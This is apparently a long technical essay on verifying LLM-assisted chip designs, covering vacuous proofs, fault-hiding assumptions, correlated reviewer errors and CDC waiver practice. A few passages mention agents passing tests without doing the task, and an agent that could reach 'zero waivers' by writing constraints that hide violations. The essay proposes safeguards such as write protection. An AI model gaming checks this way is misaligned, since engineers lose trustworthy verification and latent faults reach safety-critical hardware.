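The simulator or prover that runs the check is the least worrying part, although these tools have bugs too, and an engineer has to know how far a result extends. The proofs in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) covered between 15 and 500 clock cycles, depending on the design, so even the longest doesn't rule out a failure after cycle 500.

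A check is easiest to specify correctly when the new circuit must behave exactly like an old one. Chang, Kim and Shin (2027), in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 edit working designs to save power by stopping the clock wherever a register doesn't need it. An equivalence checker compared each edited design with the original and rejected any that behaved differently. Power fell by an average of 23.6% across five designs.

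This is the strongest form of the vendors' argument, because the model didn't write the reference. But the checker still accepts any fault that was already in the original. The engines calculated power for sample workloads that the model wrote, and nobody knows whether a real product's activity would match them.

Most new designs have no trusted original to compare with, so somebody has to write the assertions, assumptions and tests that define the check. If these are weak, each retry by an agent gives a bad change another chance to pass. If a check wrongly passes 1% of bad changes, an agent that submits a hundred unrelated bad changes has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Tom's Hardware notes that no vendor has described when its agents stop retrying or call an engineer.

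### Two proofs that pass on a faulty circuit

Suppose the processor in the brake controller reads the wheel speed from a sensor circuit. It raises a request signal, `req`, for one clock tick, and the sensor circuit must answer by raising an acknowledge signal, `ack`, one to three ticks later. The assertion in SystemVerilog is:

`req |-> ##[1:3] ack`

**A trigger that never occurs.** The specification says that the circuit accepts requests when it is idle, so the author of the assertion, whether a model or a person, adds that condition:

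`req && idle |-> ##[1:3] ack`

In this design, however, `idle` goes low on the same tick that `req` goes high, so the two are never high together. A rule of the form "if A, then B" always holds when A never happens, so the prover reports a valid proof. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. The prover would report the same result if a designer had wired `ack` permanently low and the processor never got an answer.

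**An assumption can exclude the failing input.** In this example, the assertion is the original one, without `idle`, and the circuit answers two ticks after a request but loses any request that arrives while `ack` is high. The prover would find that if the processor sends requests on ticks 1 and 3, the circuit acknowledges the first on tick 3 and never answers the second.

But provers also need assumptions, which are rules about the inputs, because otherwise they report failures for inputs that the rest of the chip never produces. Suppose someone adds the assumption that the processor never sends a request while `ack` is high:

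`ack |-> !req`

The prover no longer checks the failing case, so the assertion passes. Nobody can tell from the sensor circuit alone whether the assumption is a mistake. If the processor always waits a tick, the assumption is true and the circuit is good enough. If it doesn't, the controller will sometimes lose a wheel-speed reading even though the company has a valid proof.

### How often models write the right question

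A model can easily produce an assertion that a tool will accept. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, used a prover to test whether each generated assertion and a reference assertion implied each other. Strong general-purpose models were about as good at syntax as the researchers' specialised system. But on the more deeply nested assertions, the best general-purpose model scored an average of 22.7 percentage points lower than the specialised system on getting the meaning right.

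The information needed to write an assertion may also be scattered. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers have to combine prose, tables, diagrams and timing descriptions, then match the ideas to particular signals. An ambiguous specification makes this harder for anyone, and a model's output may follow one reading with no indication that there is another.

Even an exact query engine can't correct a badly translated question. Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026), in *Back to the Future*, stored simulation signals in a database and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn engineers' questions into database queries. The system answered 95.3% of 150 questions correctly. On questions about whether an assertion held, it was right 84.6% of the time for rules about fixed design parameters and 90.9% for rules about signals over time. These percentages are rough because the 150 questions were spread over nine kinds.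 A database returns exactly what a query specifies, so most of the errors presumably came from the model.

Models may also explain the engine's answer to the engineer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight failed proofs. It named the right signals every time but gave the right clock cycle in only four cases, and only three explanations were fully correct. A better prompt produced correct explanations for all six cases they tried it on, and the other two needed case-specific hints.

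### Checking the check

In a **vacuity check**, the prover searches for a situation in which the assertion's trigger occurs. For `req && idle` it finds none, which exposes the first faulty proof. The check doesn't expose the second, because requests still occur under the added assumption.

**Coverage** can expose the second, but only if someone thinks to list the right situation. If an engineer lists "a request arrives while `ack` is high" as a situation to cover, the prover reports that this can't happen, and the engineer can ask why. *UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lists a circuit's features, builds the coverage model from that list and writes the tests. Automated checkers gate its 31 stages and confirm, among other things, that the labels in the list, the coverage model and the tests match. The agent reached up to 100% functional coverage and found real,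 previously unknown defects. However, the 100% is measured against a list that the agent itself wrote. If the agent overlooks a feature at the start, the coverage model and the tests omit it too, and every label still matches. Models can also invent features. In a trial without these safeguards, a model given the specification of a serial port added an "underrun" case that such designs typically don't have.

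Coverage is also a weaker indicator of bug detection when a model writes tests from faulty code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined tests that models wrote for ordinary software. Suites with higher coverage tended to detect more bugs when the models worked from correct code, but the relationship was weak when the code was buggy. Earlier work cited in the study found that models also produce far fewer bug-revealing tests from buggy code. A model that writes tests for the sensor circuit should therefore start from the specification rather than the RTL.

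**Planted faults** test the assertions directly. An engineer or a program breaks the circuit and checks whether any assertion fails. If `ack` is wired permanently low and the proof still passes, the assertion is useless. Planted faults can also expose subtler gaps. If the processor sends requests on ticks 1 and 2 and the circuit answers only the first, on tick 3, the original assertion still passes because that one acknowledgement falls within three ticks of both requests.

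Krishnamurthy and colleagues automated this for seven designs. GPT-5.4 wrote the assertions and assumptions, and software planted 20 faults per round. When too many faults went undetected, the model strengthened what it had written. In the best round for each design, the assertions caught 90% to 100% of the valid faults on six designs and 36.8% on the seventh, a memory controller.

The low score may not mean the assertions are weak, because some of the planted changes to the controller's timing had no visible effect within the cycles that the proof covered. Other designs had similar survivors, such as changes to code that the tools skip. Someone therefore has to examine each survivor, and that person could miss the sensor circuit's bad assumption. The assumption would hide a planted fault that affects only requests made while `ack` is high, so the fault would survive and look just like a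 harmless survivor.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Catching 20 faults out of 20 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%. More importantly, GPT-5.4 had seen the RTL when it wrote the assertions, and the planted faults were changes to that RTL. If the original RTL contains a fault and the assertions match the RTL, fault included, they can catch every planted fault and still miss the original one.

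**Human ownership** means that a named engineer derives the assertions and assumptions from the specification, or approves them against it, and is accountable for them. For the sensor circuit, that engineer would turn the assumption about the processor into an assertion on the processor's design, so that the prover checks it. The engineer can still misread the specification.

**Write protection** keeps an agent from altering the files used to check its work. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hardware agents, doesn't let the agent edit the testbenches, reference models or tool scripts. It then rebuilds the agent's design with clean scripts and tests it under conditions the agent hasn't seen. A company would also have to protect its assumptions and waiver files, since these affect what an engine reports. Write protection doesn't fix errors already in the protected files, such as a bad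 assumption made before the directory was locked.

Agents have sometimes passed a test without doing the task. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) therefore recommends giving the agent useful feedback while it repairs a design, but using separate tests, such as randomised ones, to judge the final design. Like any other tests, these can be wrong if the person who writes them misunderstands the circuit.

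### Two reviewers who each miss 5%

All these measures work better if the check is independent of the work. Two checks are independent if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely. That is plausible only if they differ in several ways:

- **Information.** One works from the RTL and the other from the specification, for instance.
- **Method.** A prover searches all reachable states, while a language model reads the code.
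- **Causes of error.** Two models trained on the same text, or two engineers taught the same wrong rule about signal widths, may share a mistake even if they never see each other's work.

A prover that checks a model's RTL against the same model's assertion has an independent method but not independent information.

Independence matters a great deal for the numbers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of faults, and the company sends a module back if either of them objects. A fault then gets through only if both miss it:

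$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed})$$

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Faults missed by both | In 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 125 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100% (the same misses) | 5% | 500 |

If the errors are independent, the second reviewer removes 95% of the remaining faults. If they are identical, the second reviewer removes none.

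Two reviewers can miss the same faults even if neither influences the other, because some faults are harder to find. Suppose 90% of faults are easy and always found, and each reviewer has a separate 50% chance of missing each of the others. Each reviewer then misses 5% of all faults. Both miss a quarter of the hard faults, which is 2.5% of all faults. This is ten times the 0.25% expected from multiplying the two 5% miss rates as if the errors were independent.

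A supplier therefore has to give both reviewers the same faulty cases and count the faults that both miss, rather than multiply two miss rates measured separately. To support a claim that both miss at most 0.25% of faults, at the usual 95% confidence, it would need 1,197 cases with no joint miss. The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct modules, the pair rejects between 10% and 20% of them.

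### Whether different models make different mistakes

Programs written separately can still share errors. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

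Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for three would have been below one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the gain expected from independence. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a company doesn't get an independent reviewer by telling the same model to act as a sceptical expert. Shared failures were also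 more common on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which worry safety engineers most.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For reviewing RTL, Mahmud found that a vote among models from three providers only matched the best single reviewer.

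It is less clear whether better models share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things. The reliability of a pair of reviewers depends on how often both are wrong, which their rate of agreement on wrong answers doesn't show. A supplier has to measure how often both of its models are wrong on its own kind of design.

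### One model checking another's RTL

The evidence closest to chip design comes from *NoTB*, by Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026). They had four models, each from a different company, write five designs for each of 78 hardware tasks, and had each model judge the designs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29% of the faulty designs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 3% of them, but also only 14% of the correct ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 20% of the faulty designs, compared with 1.8% in Mahmud's test, which used different tasks and prompts.

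The rate at which reviewer models accepted faulty designs also depended on which model had written them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 37% of its own faulty designs and 8% of Qwen 3 Coder's. Gemini accepted 48% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 11% of Qwen 3 Coder's, so GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes may be harder to detect, rather than GPT-OSS-120B being more lenient with its own work. In either case, a company that uses one model to check another's output, as NVIDIA plans to, would need to test that particular combination.

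Alvanaki and colleagues then used a prover to group the designs for each task that behaved identically on every possible input. They accepted the largest group only if it included designs from all four models. Of the 70 tasks they could evaluate, 19 met this requirement, and the accepted design was correct for 18 of them. Without the requirement that all four models be represented, the largest group was correct for 63% of the tasks.

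Agreement among all four models was less reliable when simulation with model-written tests, instead of the prover, was used to judge which designs matched. It was then right only 43% to 84% of the time, depending on which model had written the tests. For one task, tests written by Claude put four faulty designs in the same group as sixteen correct ones, because no test triggered the difference between them.

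With only 19 accepted tasks, the true share of correct designs could be anywhere from 75% to 99%. The method also leaves the other 51 tasks undecided, and these probably include most of the hard ones. Alvanaki and colleagues offer it as a way to choose which designs can skip early checks, not as a replacement for verification. For a brake controller, even skipping early checks would need separate justification.

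The method failed on one task, where models from four companies wrote designs that a prover confirmed were equivalent but that were all wrong. The proof showed only that the designs agreed with one another. If the watchdog's specification mistakenly used *equal to*, the designs would again be equivalent and wrong, because every model that followed the specification would make the same comparison.

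## Waivers: when a model recommends ignoring a warning

Rule checkers find faults that people have missed, but they protect a chip only if somebody acts on their reports. On a large chip, most of the reported violations may be harmless, and sorting them is slow, dull work, so it is an obvious job for a language model. If the model recommends ignoring a real fault and an engineer agrees, the fault can stay in the chip even though the checker detected it.

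### What a waiver is

A waiver is a stored record that identifies one or more violations and includes a reason for accepting them. It makes the tool omit those violations from its normal reports but does not change the circuit.

Several other actions also make a violation go away, or seem to. Suppose the watchdog in the brake controller keeps its bite threshold in a register on the main clock and compares it with the count on the always-on clock. The clock domain crossing (CDC) tool reports that the 32 bits of the threshold cross without synchronisation. The engineer has these options:

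| Action | What it means here | What happens if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Add a circuit that transfers the whole threshold safely | The new circuit may have its own fault, which the tool can still report |
| Waiver | Leave the circuit alone and record why the crossing is acceptable | The fault stays and the tool stops reporting it |
| Design constraint | Tell the tool, before it runs, that the threshold is constant | The tool never reports the violation, so there is no waiver to review |
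| False-alarm label | Record that the tool is wrong and the threshold is in fact synchronised | Engineers ignore a real violation, although the tool may go on reporting it |
| Coverage exclusion | Remove "the threshold changes while the watchdog runs" from the situations that tests must exercise | Nobody tests that situation |

For a critical crossing, AMD's *Summary by Type* gives engineers the first two choices, which are to fix the RTL or waive the violation. EEJournal's *Simpler CDC Exception Handling* uses "waivers" more loosely, for the marks that engineers put on false positives one at a time. But a waiver can also accept a real violation. The threshold does lack a synchroniser, for example, and an engineer might accept that because the value never changes. A reviewer has to check whether the tool misread the circuit if the waiver marks a false alarm, or whether the circumstances that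 make the violation harmless will last if it accepts a real one.

### What the tool stops doing

In Vivado, AMD's software for designing FPGAs, engineers can waive CDC violations, design-rule violations and departures from AMD's recommended methodology. A waived violation no longer appears in the default reports, according to AMD's *Generating and Waiving Design Checks* (2025). Vivado also leaves waived design-rule violations out of the mandatory checks it runs before it optimises, places and routes the design, and before it writes the file that configures the chip, so they can no longer stop the build.

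Vivado keeps waived violations, and an engineer can request a report of only those or a report that ignores waivers and lists every violation. The default report looks the same whether a violation was waived or never existed, so someone has to request one of the other reports to see the difference. AMD recommends verifying that the waivers cover only the expected violations before generating the final configuration file.

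Each waiver records its creator's name, the date and time, and a short description, but the name may not be reliable. AMD's *Creating Waivers from a Violation Object* (2025) explains that if the command doesn't include a user name, Vivado fills in the ID of whoever is running the tool. The command also accepts a different name. If an agent runs Vivado from an engineer's account, the record will by default show that engineer as the author of a waiver they may never have seen. The record has no separate place for an approver, supporting evidence or an expiry date, so a company has to keep those somewhere else.

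### How a waiver hides a different fault

A waiver with a good reason behind it can still hide a real fault if it also matches other signals, most simply through a wildcard. Suppose a model proposes to waive every crossing whose signal name begins with `wdog_`, because all the current violations in the watchdog concern the threshold. Six months later an engineer adds `wdog_pause`, which stops the count while the chip sleeps, and forgets to synchronise it. The tool finds the missing synchroniser but leaves it out of the report because the name fits the pattern, even though the reason for the waiver applied only to the threshold.

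Real waiver files can be broad. OpenSecura's *cdc waivers*, from an open-source chip project, sorts its entries into files by category, such as data, fan-out and resets. One entry waives several rules for signals that leave the chip through its pads, with the comment "For IO PADs, Clock does not matter." That may well be true of every pad the entry matches, but the comment includes no evidence for it and no description of what change to the chip would make it false.

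A waiver can also apply to the wrong violation. In Vivado, a violation consists of text and design objects in a fixed order, such as the start and end pins of a crossing. AMD's *Creating Waivers from the Command Line* (2025) warns that a waiver with its arguments in the wrong order may match nothing or may waive the wrong violation. It recommends creating one example from a real violation, exporting it and copying its format. The risk is relevant to language models because one of their typical errors is to write text in almost the right format. A waiver that matches nothing is harmless, since the violation stays in the report, but one that matches the wrong crossing hides a violation that nobody meant to waive.

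Even a correct waiver may come to cover different circuit elements after it is approved. When Vivado copies an element to improve timing, it automatically adds the copy to any waiver that names the original, without anyone approving the change. If an element disappears, Vivado removes it from the waiver, and deletes the waiver if it has nothing left to refer to. If an engineer renames the element, the waiver still refers to the old name and becomes invalid, so the violation reappears. That is safe unless the team reloads its waivers from a file for each build and somebody later gives the old name to a new signal, because the waiver could then apply to that signal.

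Finally, the report itself may be incomplete. By default, Vivado reports only one CDC violation for each endpoint and pair of clocks, even if there are others. AMD's *CDC Rules Precedence* (2023) lists which rules take precedence, and the order doesn't follow severity, since the top rule is informational and the next is critical. In the exercise in AMD's *Step 6*, an engineer waives two critical violations, reruns the report, and finds two informational ones that the critical ones had masked. These turn out to be harmless because the circuit has a five-stage synchroniser. If one had been a real fault, a team that waived the first violations without rerunning the report would have missed it. A model that works from the default report can likewise explain the violation it was given but not any that violation masks.

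### Why waivers accumulate

Modern chips divide their circuits into many clock domains, each with its own clock, mainly to save power. Every signal that passes from one domain to another is a potential violation. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Domain Crossing Nightmares*, a round table with five tool vendors, participants spoke of 200 to 300 clock domains on one chip, more than 15 reset domains and 60 or 70 power domains. The blocks also come from different suppliers, often with poor documentation, so the engineer who sees the violation may not know what the signal is for.

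The lists of violations are therefore long. *Crossed Wires On Domains*, which Semiconductor Engineering published in December 2019, describes engineers who run the tools, get 100,000 violations and have to work out where to start. A Synopsys white paper reports millions on the largest chips, though Synopsys sells software to reduce that number and may have an incentive to overstate it.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *So Many Waivers Hiding Issues*, the second part of the round table, Godwin Maben of Synopsys recalled cases with 300,000 waivers in use and said that among hundreds of thousands there will be one "that could get you". The page is undated, but Siemens EDA listed the third part and mentioned the first two in a roundup of 29 November 2018, so the conversation took place before then, and before language models had any part in this work. The figure is one vendor's recollection of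 bad cases rather than an average. At five minutes each, 300,000 waivers would take one engineer more than twelve years to review, so it is hard to believe that anybody had thought carefully about each one.

Waivers also remain in use after the project they were written for, because a block reused in the next chip brings its waiver file with it. An engineer who deletes an old waiver then has to investigate the violation it suppressed. Nothing prompts anyone to remove a wrong waiver until the fault it hides produces a symptom.

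Maben said that Synopsys does not usually recommend waivers. He wanted the architect to give the tool more information beforehand so that it never reports the harmless crossings, and he mentioned a customer who demands zero waivers at sign-off. Pete Hardee of Cadence replied that "waivers are inevitable". He considered an architect's statement that a crossing is harmless to be a waiver too. He wanted it to be clearly distinct from the waivers that implementers write, and to stay with the block so that the same question doesn't come up on every chip.

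Maben conceded much of this, saying that the information needed for zero waivers becomes too large for a third person to read, and that customers could no longer reach zero once they added power domains. Joe Hupcey of Mentor, now part of Siemens, had seen only military and aerospace customers succeed, on long projects with little staff turnover. He also knew of an automotive customer that specified everything in advance and audited its waivers afterwards.

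Hardee's argument seems stronger. Moving a claim from a waiver into a constraint doesn't make it any truer, and it makes the claim harder to find. A report generated without waivers shows every waived violation, but not violations that a false constraint suppressed. This matters in practice with an agent, because an agent given the goal of zero waivers could reach it by writing constraints. It would be better to count unproven claims, wherever the team has put them. One clear advantage of Maben's approach is that a block's supplier knows more about the block than its buyer does. *CDC 0.3 Public Review Draft 2024.07.15* (2024), a draft standard from the industry body Accellera, defines a common way to pass such information along with a block.

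### A threshold that supposedly never changes

Engineers call a signal quasi-static if software sets it once and it then stays the same during operation. A quasi-static signal can often cross between clocks without a synchroniser, because the receiving circuit only reads it when it is steady. This is one of the most common reasons for a CDC waiver, and it is the one a model might offer for the watchdog's threshold:

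*The start-up code writes the threshold once and then locks the settings, so the threshold is static during operation and the crossing is safe.*

To accept this, an engineer needs to know that the threshold doesn't change while the watchdog is using it. The signal that enables the watchdog also has to arrive in the always-on domain after the threshold has settled. The first condition can be written as an assertion, clocked by the main clock:

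`wdog_en |-> $stable(bite_threshold)`

The property requires that whenever the watchdog is enabled, the threshold has the same value as one tick earlier. A prover that makes no assumptions about the software finds a counterexample almost at once, in which software enables the watchdog on one tick and writes a new threshold on the next. The lock doesn't prevent this, because software can do both before setting the lock.

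The company then has three reasonable choices. It can fix the crossing, which takes more than a synchroniser on each of the 32 wires, since the bits could still arrive on different ticks. The circuit needs a handshake that hands over the whole value at once. It can change the RTL so that the hardware ignores writes to the threshold while the watchdog is enabled. The assertion then holds for any software, and the waiver rests on a proof with no conditions. Or it can leave the hardware alone and add an assumption to the proof, that software never writes the threshold while the watchdog is enabled:

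`wdog_en |-> !threshold_write`

The assertion passes under this assumption. But the assumption is nearly the same as the waiver's claim, so the proof shows only that the hardware works correctly if the software does. The remaining evidence has to come from the software. Somebody must find every piece of code that writes the register, confirm that it does so before enabling the watchdog, and make that order a written requirement that the firmware team owns.

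Suppose the company does all that, and the waiver is sound. A year later the firmware team, none of whom has heard of the waiver, adds a slow memory test at start-up. The new code sets the watchdog's limit to 20,000 ticks, enables the watchdog, runs the test, shortens the limit to 10,000 and then locks the settings.

The threshold now changes while the watchdog is running. If the change arrives very close to a tick of the always-on clock, the comparison may use some of the old bits and some of the new. The only bits that are 1 in both 20,000 and 10,000 are those worth 1,024 and 512. In the worst case, every other bit reads as 0, and for one tick the watchdog compares its count with 1,536. If the count is then 5,000, below both the old and new limits, the watchdog bites and restarts a brake controller whose software is working normally. Laboratory tests could easily miss this fault because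 the change has to arrive so close to a tick.

The RTL has not changed in the meantime, the proof still passes under its assumption, and the CDC report is still clean. The model's explanation is still partly true, because the software still locks the settings.

Simulating the new firmware with the assertion switched on would expose the problem if the simulation reaches the second write. For teams that waive too freely, Hupcey also described injecting the effects of unreliable crossings into the ordinary regression tests to see whether anything fails. This could make a rare event repeatable if the tests include the change of threshold.

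### A proof and a plausible explanation

Hardee described automating this kind of decision by having the tool create an assertion that the signal doesn't change. If the assertion passes, the engineer can waive the violation, and if it fails, the violation stands. Cadence advertises this sort of automatic waiving for its *Jasper CDC App*, along with checks on the assumptions engineers use to justify waivers.

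A language model could help by noticing that a register looks like a configuration setting, proposing that it is quasi-static, and writing the assertion to test this. If the guess is wrong, the proof fails and the violation stays in the report. If the model instead writes only the explanation in italics above, a wrong guess may end up as a waiver, because the explanation reads just as well when start-up code contradicts it. Claude Haiku 5.5's account of the broken register in Mahmud's test was plausible and wrong in the same way.

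| | Waiver backed by a proof | Waiver backed by an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it rests on | An assertion, a prover's result and a list of assumptions | A paragraph of text |
| If the claim is false | The prover can produce a counterexample, unless an assumption excludes it | Someone has to notice |
| When the design changes | A script reruns the proof | A person has to read the reason again |
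| Main weakness | A false assumption, or a trigger that never occurs | Any error in the model's reading of the design |

There seems to be no published measurement of how often models get waiver decisions wrong. The March 2026 programme of DVCon U.S., a leading verification conference, includes a Siemens tutorial on AI agents for RTL sign-off and many other talks on AI, but no paper whose title concerns the accuracy of waivers (*Conference Proceedings 2026*, 2026). A vendor or chip company may have private figures, but a supplier without them has no error rate to put into a safety argument.

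The closest study is about coverage exclusions. Mohan (2026), in *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis*, describes ARGUS, a system at Google that deals with the parts of a design that tests have not yet exercised. Mohan estimates that 3.5% to 35% of the coverage points in adaptable designs can never be reached, for example because a setting switches off their circuit. ARGUS extracts the legal modes and parameter ranges from the specification and the code. If a module has more than ten untested points, ARGUS groups them by likely cause; otherwise it examines them one by one. It writes a test for each point that legal inputs can reach, and an exclusion with a justification for each point that they can't.

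Over five designs, ARGUS excluded 21,071 points, and Mohan's own audit found none that a test could have reached. The points are far from independent. In an encryption circuit from OpenTitan, 4,016 of the 4,120 exclusions follow from the setting `SecMasking` being 0. The justifications fall into twelve classes. If each class counts as one case, the audit puts the share of wrong exclusions below 22%, compared with about 0.015% if every point counts separately.

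Some of the exclusions also deserve another review. In OpenTitan's serial port, 48 of the 70 exclusions concern the upper twelve bits of a 24-bit timeout counter. Those bits are unreachable only if something stops the counter before it reaches them, and Mohan doesn't state a limit. If software can set a long timeout, the bits can be reached, only slowly. Another 93 exclusions, in the encryption circuit, concern guards on duplicated control logic. Presumably no legal input can trigger these guards, because they respond to faults in the silicon, but in a brake controller they would be among the parts that most need testing. The reason for all 4,016 exclusions no longer applies if a customer sets `SecMasking` to 1.

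The study doesn't show how well a model would do without the justifications. Mohan warns that a simple loop around a language model may invent exclusions, and compares ARGUS with such a loop on cost and coverage, but doesn't report how many false exclusions the loop made. A wrong exclusion is also less dangerous than a wrong CDC waiver, because the excluded code may still be correct, whereas a wrongly waived violation is by definition a fault.

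### Fifty faults and a 2% error rate

If a model refuses to waive a harmless violation, an engineer spends a few minutes on it, whereas waiving a real fault has a lasting effect. The rule checker may still report a fault that a reviewer model overlooks in RTL, but once a model waives a fault the checker has found, the checker stops reporting it. A company arguing for high tool error detection therefore can't cite the CDC tool as the safeguard that catches the model's wrong waivers.

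Suppose that 50 real faults lie among the violations on a chip, and that the model wrongly waives each one with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one fault escapes is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

So a model that is right about 98% of the faults will probably let one through. A 2% miss rate isn't pessimistic. Several of the better models in Mahmud's test missed more, although their task was different and arguably harder.

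To bring the probability of any escape down to 5%, the model could waive only about one real fault in a thousand. To demonstrate that with a known-answer test, a supplier would need to run roughly 2,900 faulty cases without a miss. The test would also need a trustworthy answer key. A company's old waivers are a bad one because some are probably wrong, and a model that agreed with all of them would repeat those mistakes and still get a perfect score.

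If the errors aren't independent, an escape can be less likely but involve more faults. Suppose the 50 faults come in five groups of ten and the model treats every fault in a group alike. The chance of any escape falls to about 10%, but an escape then lets through all ten faults in a group. A wildcard in a waiver has the same effect, because one bad decision covers everything it matches.

Overall accuracy is a very poor guide to all this. Take 10,000 violations, including the 50 faults, and two imaginary models:

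| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless violations waived | 95% | 60% |
| Real faults waived | 2% | 0.1% |
| Violations left for engineers | about 550 | about 4,030 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that at least one fault escapes | 64% | 5% |

The strict model looks much worse on accuracy and leaves about 290 more hours of work, at five minutes per violation. For a brake controller that is a cheap way to remove most of the risk. (A model that waived everything would be 99.5% accurate.)

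The people who approve waivers reduce the risk further. If one engineer catches 90% of the lenient model's wrong waivers, the chance of an escape falls from 64% to about 10%. If a second person catches half of the remaining wrong waivers, it falls to about 5%. These percentages are invented, and reviewers tend to catch fewer bad proposals after seeing a long run of sound ones.

### A workable procedure

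In a procedure that takes these problems seriously, the model has no permission to edit the waiver or constraint files. It fills in a proposal, and the waiver takes effect only when two people have signed it. For the watchdog's threshold, with the hardware change that blocks writes while the watchdog is enabled, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule and place | Unsynchronised crossing, from `bite_threshold[31:0]` to the watchdog's comparison |
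| Violations it should hide | 32, one for each bit |
| Claim | The threshold doesn't change while the watchdog is enabled |
| Evidence | Proof of the assertion, and a trace in which the watchdog is enabled |
| Assumptions | The enable signal arrives after the threshold has settled; owner: the watchdog's designer |
| Expires on | Any change to the watchdog's RTL, its clocks or the constraint files |
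| Proposed by | The model's name and version |
| Signed by | The engineer responsible for the watchdog, and a second engineer |

**The claim** must be falsifiable. "This is a configuration register" isn't enough, because a configuration register can change at the wrong time. If nobody can write the claim as an assertion, the team should mark the waiver as unproven and attach the best evidence it has, such as a simulation with the real firmware.

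A waiver should cover one rule and one crossing. A wildcard can reasonably cover the bits of a single signal, but not names that don't exist yet. Recording the expected number of violations is a simple safeguard, since a waiver that should hide 32 but hides 33 is hiding something new. Vivado's summary report counts the waived violations and the waivers that match nothing, which may have the wrong target. AMD warns that these counts can be out of date unless the engineer reruns the underlying checks first.

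The named engineer should be someone who knows what the signal is for and will answer for the decision. The second signature is an old idea. Hupcey described a mechanism that holds one person's waiver in a queue until someone else signs it off, and the most risk-averse customers preferred it despite the extra reviewing. If the claim depends on software, the second person should come from the firmware team. In the memory test example, signing the waiver would have been the firmware team's only chance to learn that its code must not change the threshold.

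Requiring two signatures on each of 10,000 waivers would be impractical, or the signatures would become a formality. One approval can cover a group of violations if each violation has its own passing proof, the proofs all establish the same kind of claim, and the list of violations is attached. Fixing the common causes of violations helps more. At the round table, Alex Gnusin of Aldec proposed an industry library of trusted synchronisers that CDC tools would recognise. Several vendors there had customers who already built their own.

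Expiry is the step that existing tools support least. Siemens' Calibre Auto-Waivers, a tool for checking chip layouts, has the slogan "Waived Once, Waived Forever". That is defensible for a layout because the waiver belongs to a fixed geometric shape. A waiver about behaviour should lapse when anything it relies on changes, including, if it relies on software, every new version of the firmware that can write the register. A company can do this with a script that stores a fingerprint of the relevant files and suspends the waiver when the fingerprint changes. If the waiver has a proof, the script can rerun the proof and restore the waiver if the proof passes and its assumptions haven't changed. A waiver with only an explanation has to go back to two people, so engineers have a good reason to prefer proofs.

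Before sign-off, someone reruns the full report with all waivers switched off, showing every violation at each endpoint rather than only the one that takes precedence. A script compares the result with the signed records, and any violation without a record goes to an engineer. The team also has to compare the constraint files with the last approved version, because even the unwaived report omits any violation that a constraint suppresses.

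## What human approval adds, and when it adds little

Most arguments for using a model's recommendations end by requiring a person to sign off, as the waiver procedure does. Signing makes that person responsible for the decision, but it doesn't mean they could have stopped it or were likely to notice that it was wrong.

### One approval record

Suppose a model has sorted the clock domain crossing violations on the brake controller's chip, and an engineer works through its recommendations. One of them concerns `wdog_pause`, the signal that stops the watchdog's count while the chip sleeps:

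| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Violation | `wdog_pause` reaches the watchdog's counter without a synchroniser |
| Model's recommendation | Waive |
| Model's reason | Software sets this signal once at start-up |
| Decision | Approved |
| Approved by | The engineer responsible for the watchdog |
| Time of approval | 16:42:31 (previous approval: 16:42:17) |

The reason is false because the signal changes whenever the chip goes to sleep or wakes up, and the watchdog may misread it during the change.

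If the fault reaches a vehicle, the company can look up who accepted it, so the record establishes responsibility. It doesn't show what would have happened if the engineer had refused. In a sound process, the violation would have gone back on the list and held up sign-off, but in a bad one, a project manager would have passed it to someone more willing to sign, or the waiver would already have been in the build. Some agent software does guarantee that the approver can stop an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms whose agents pause before a consequential step and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

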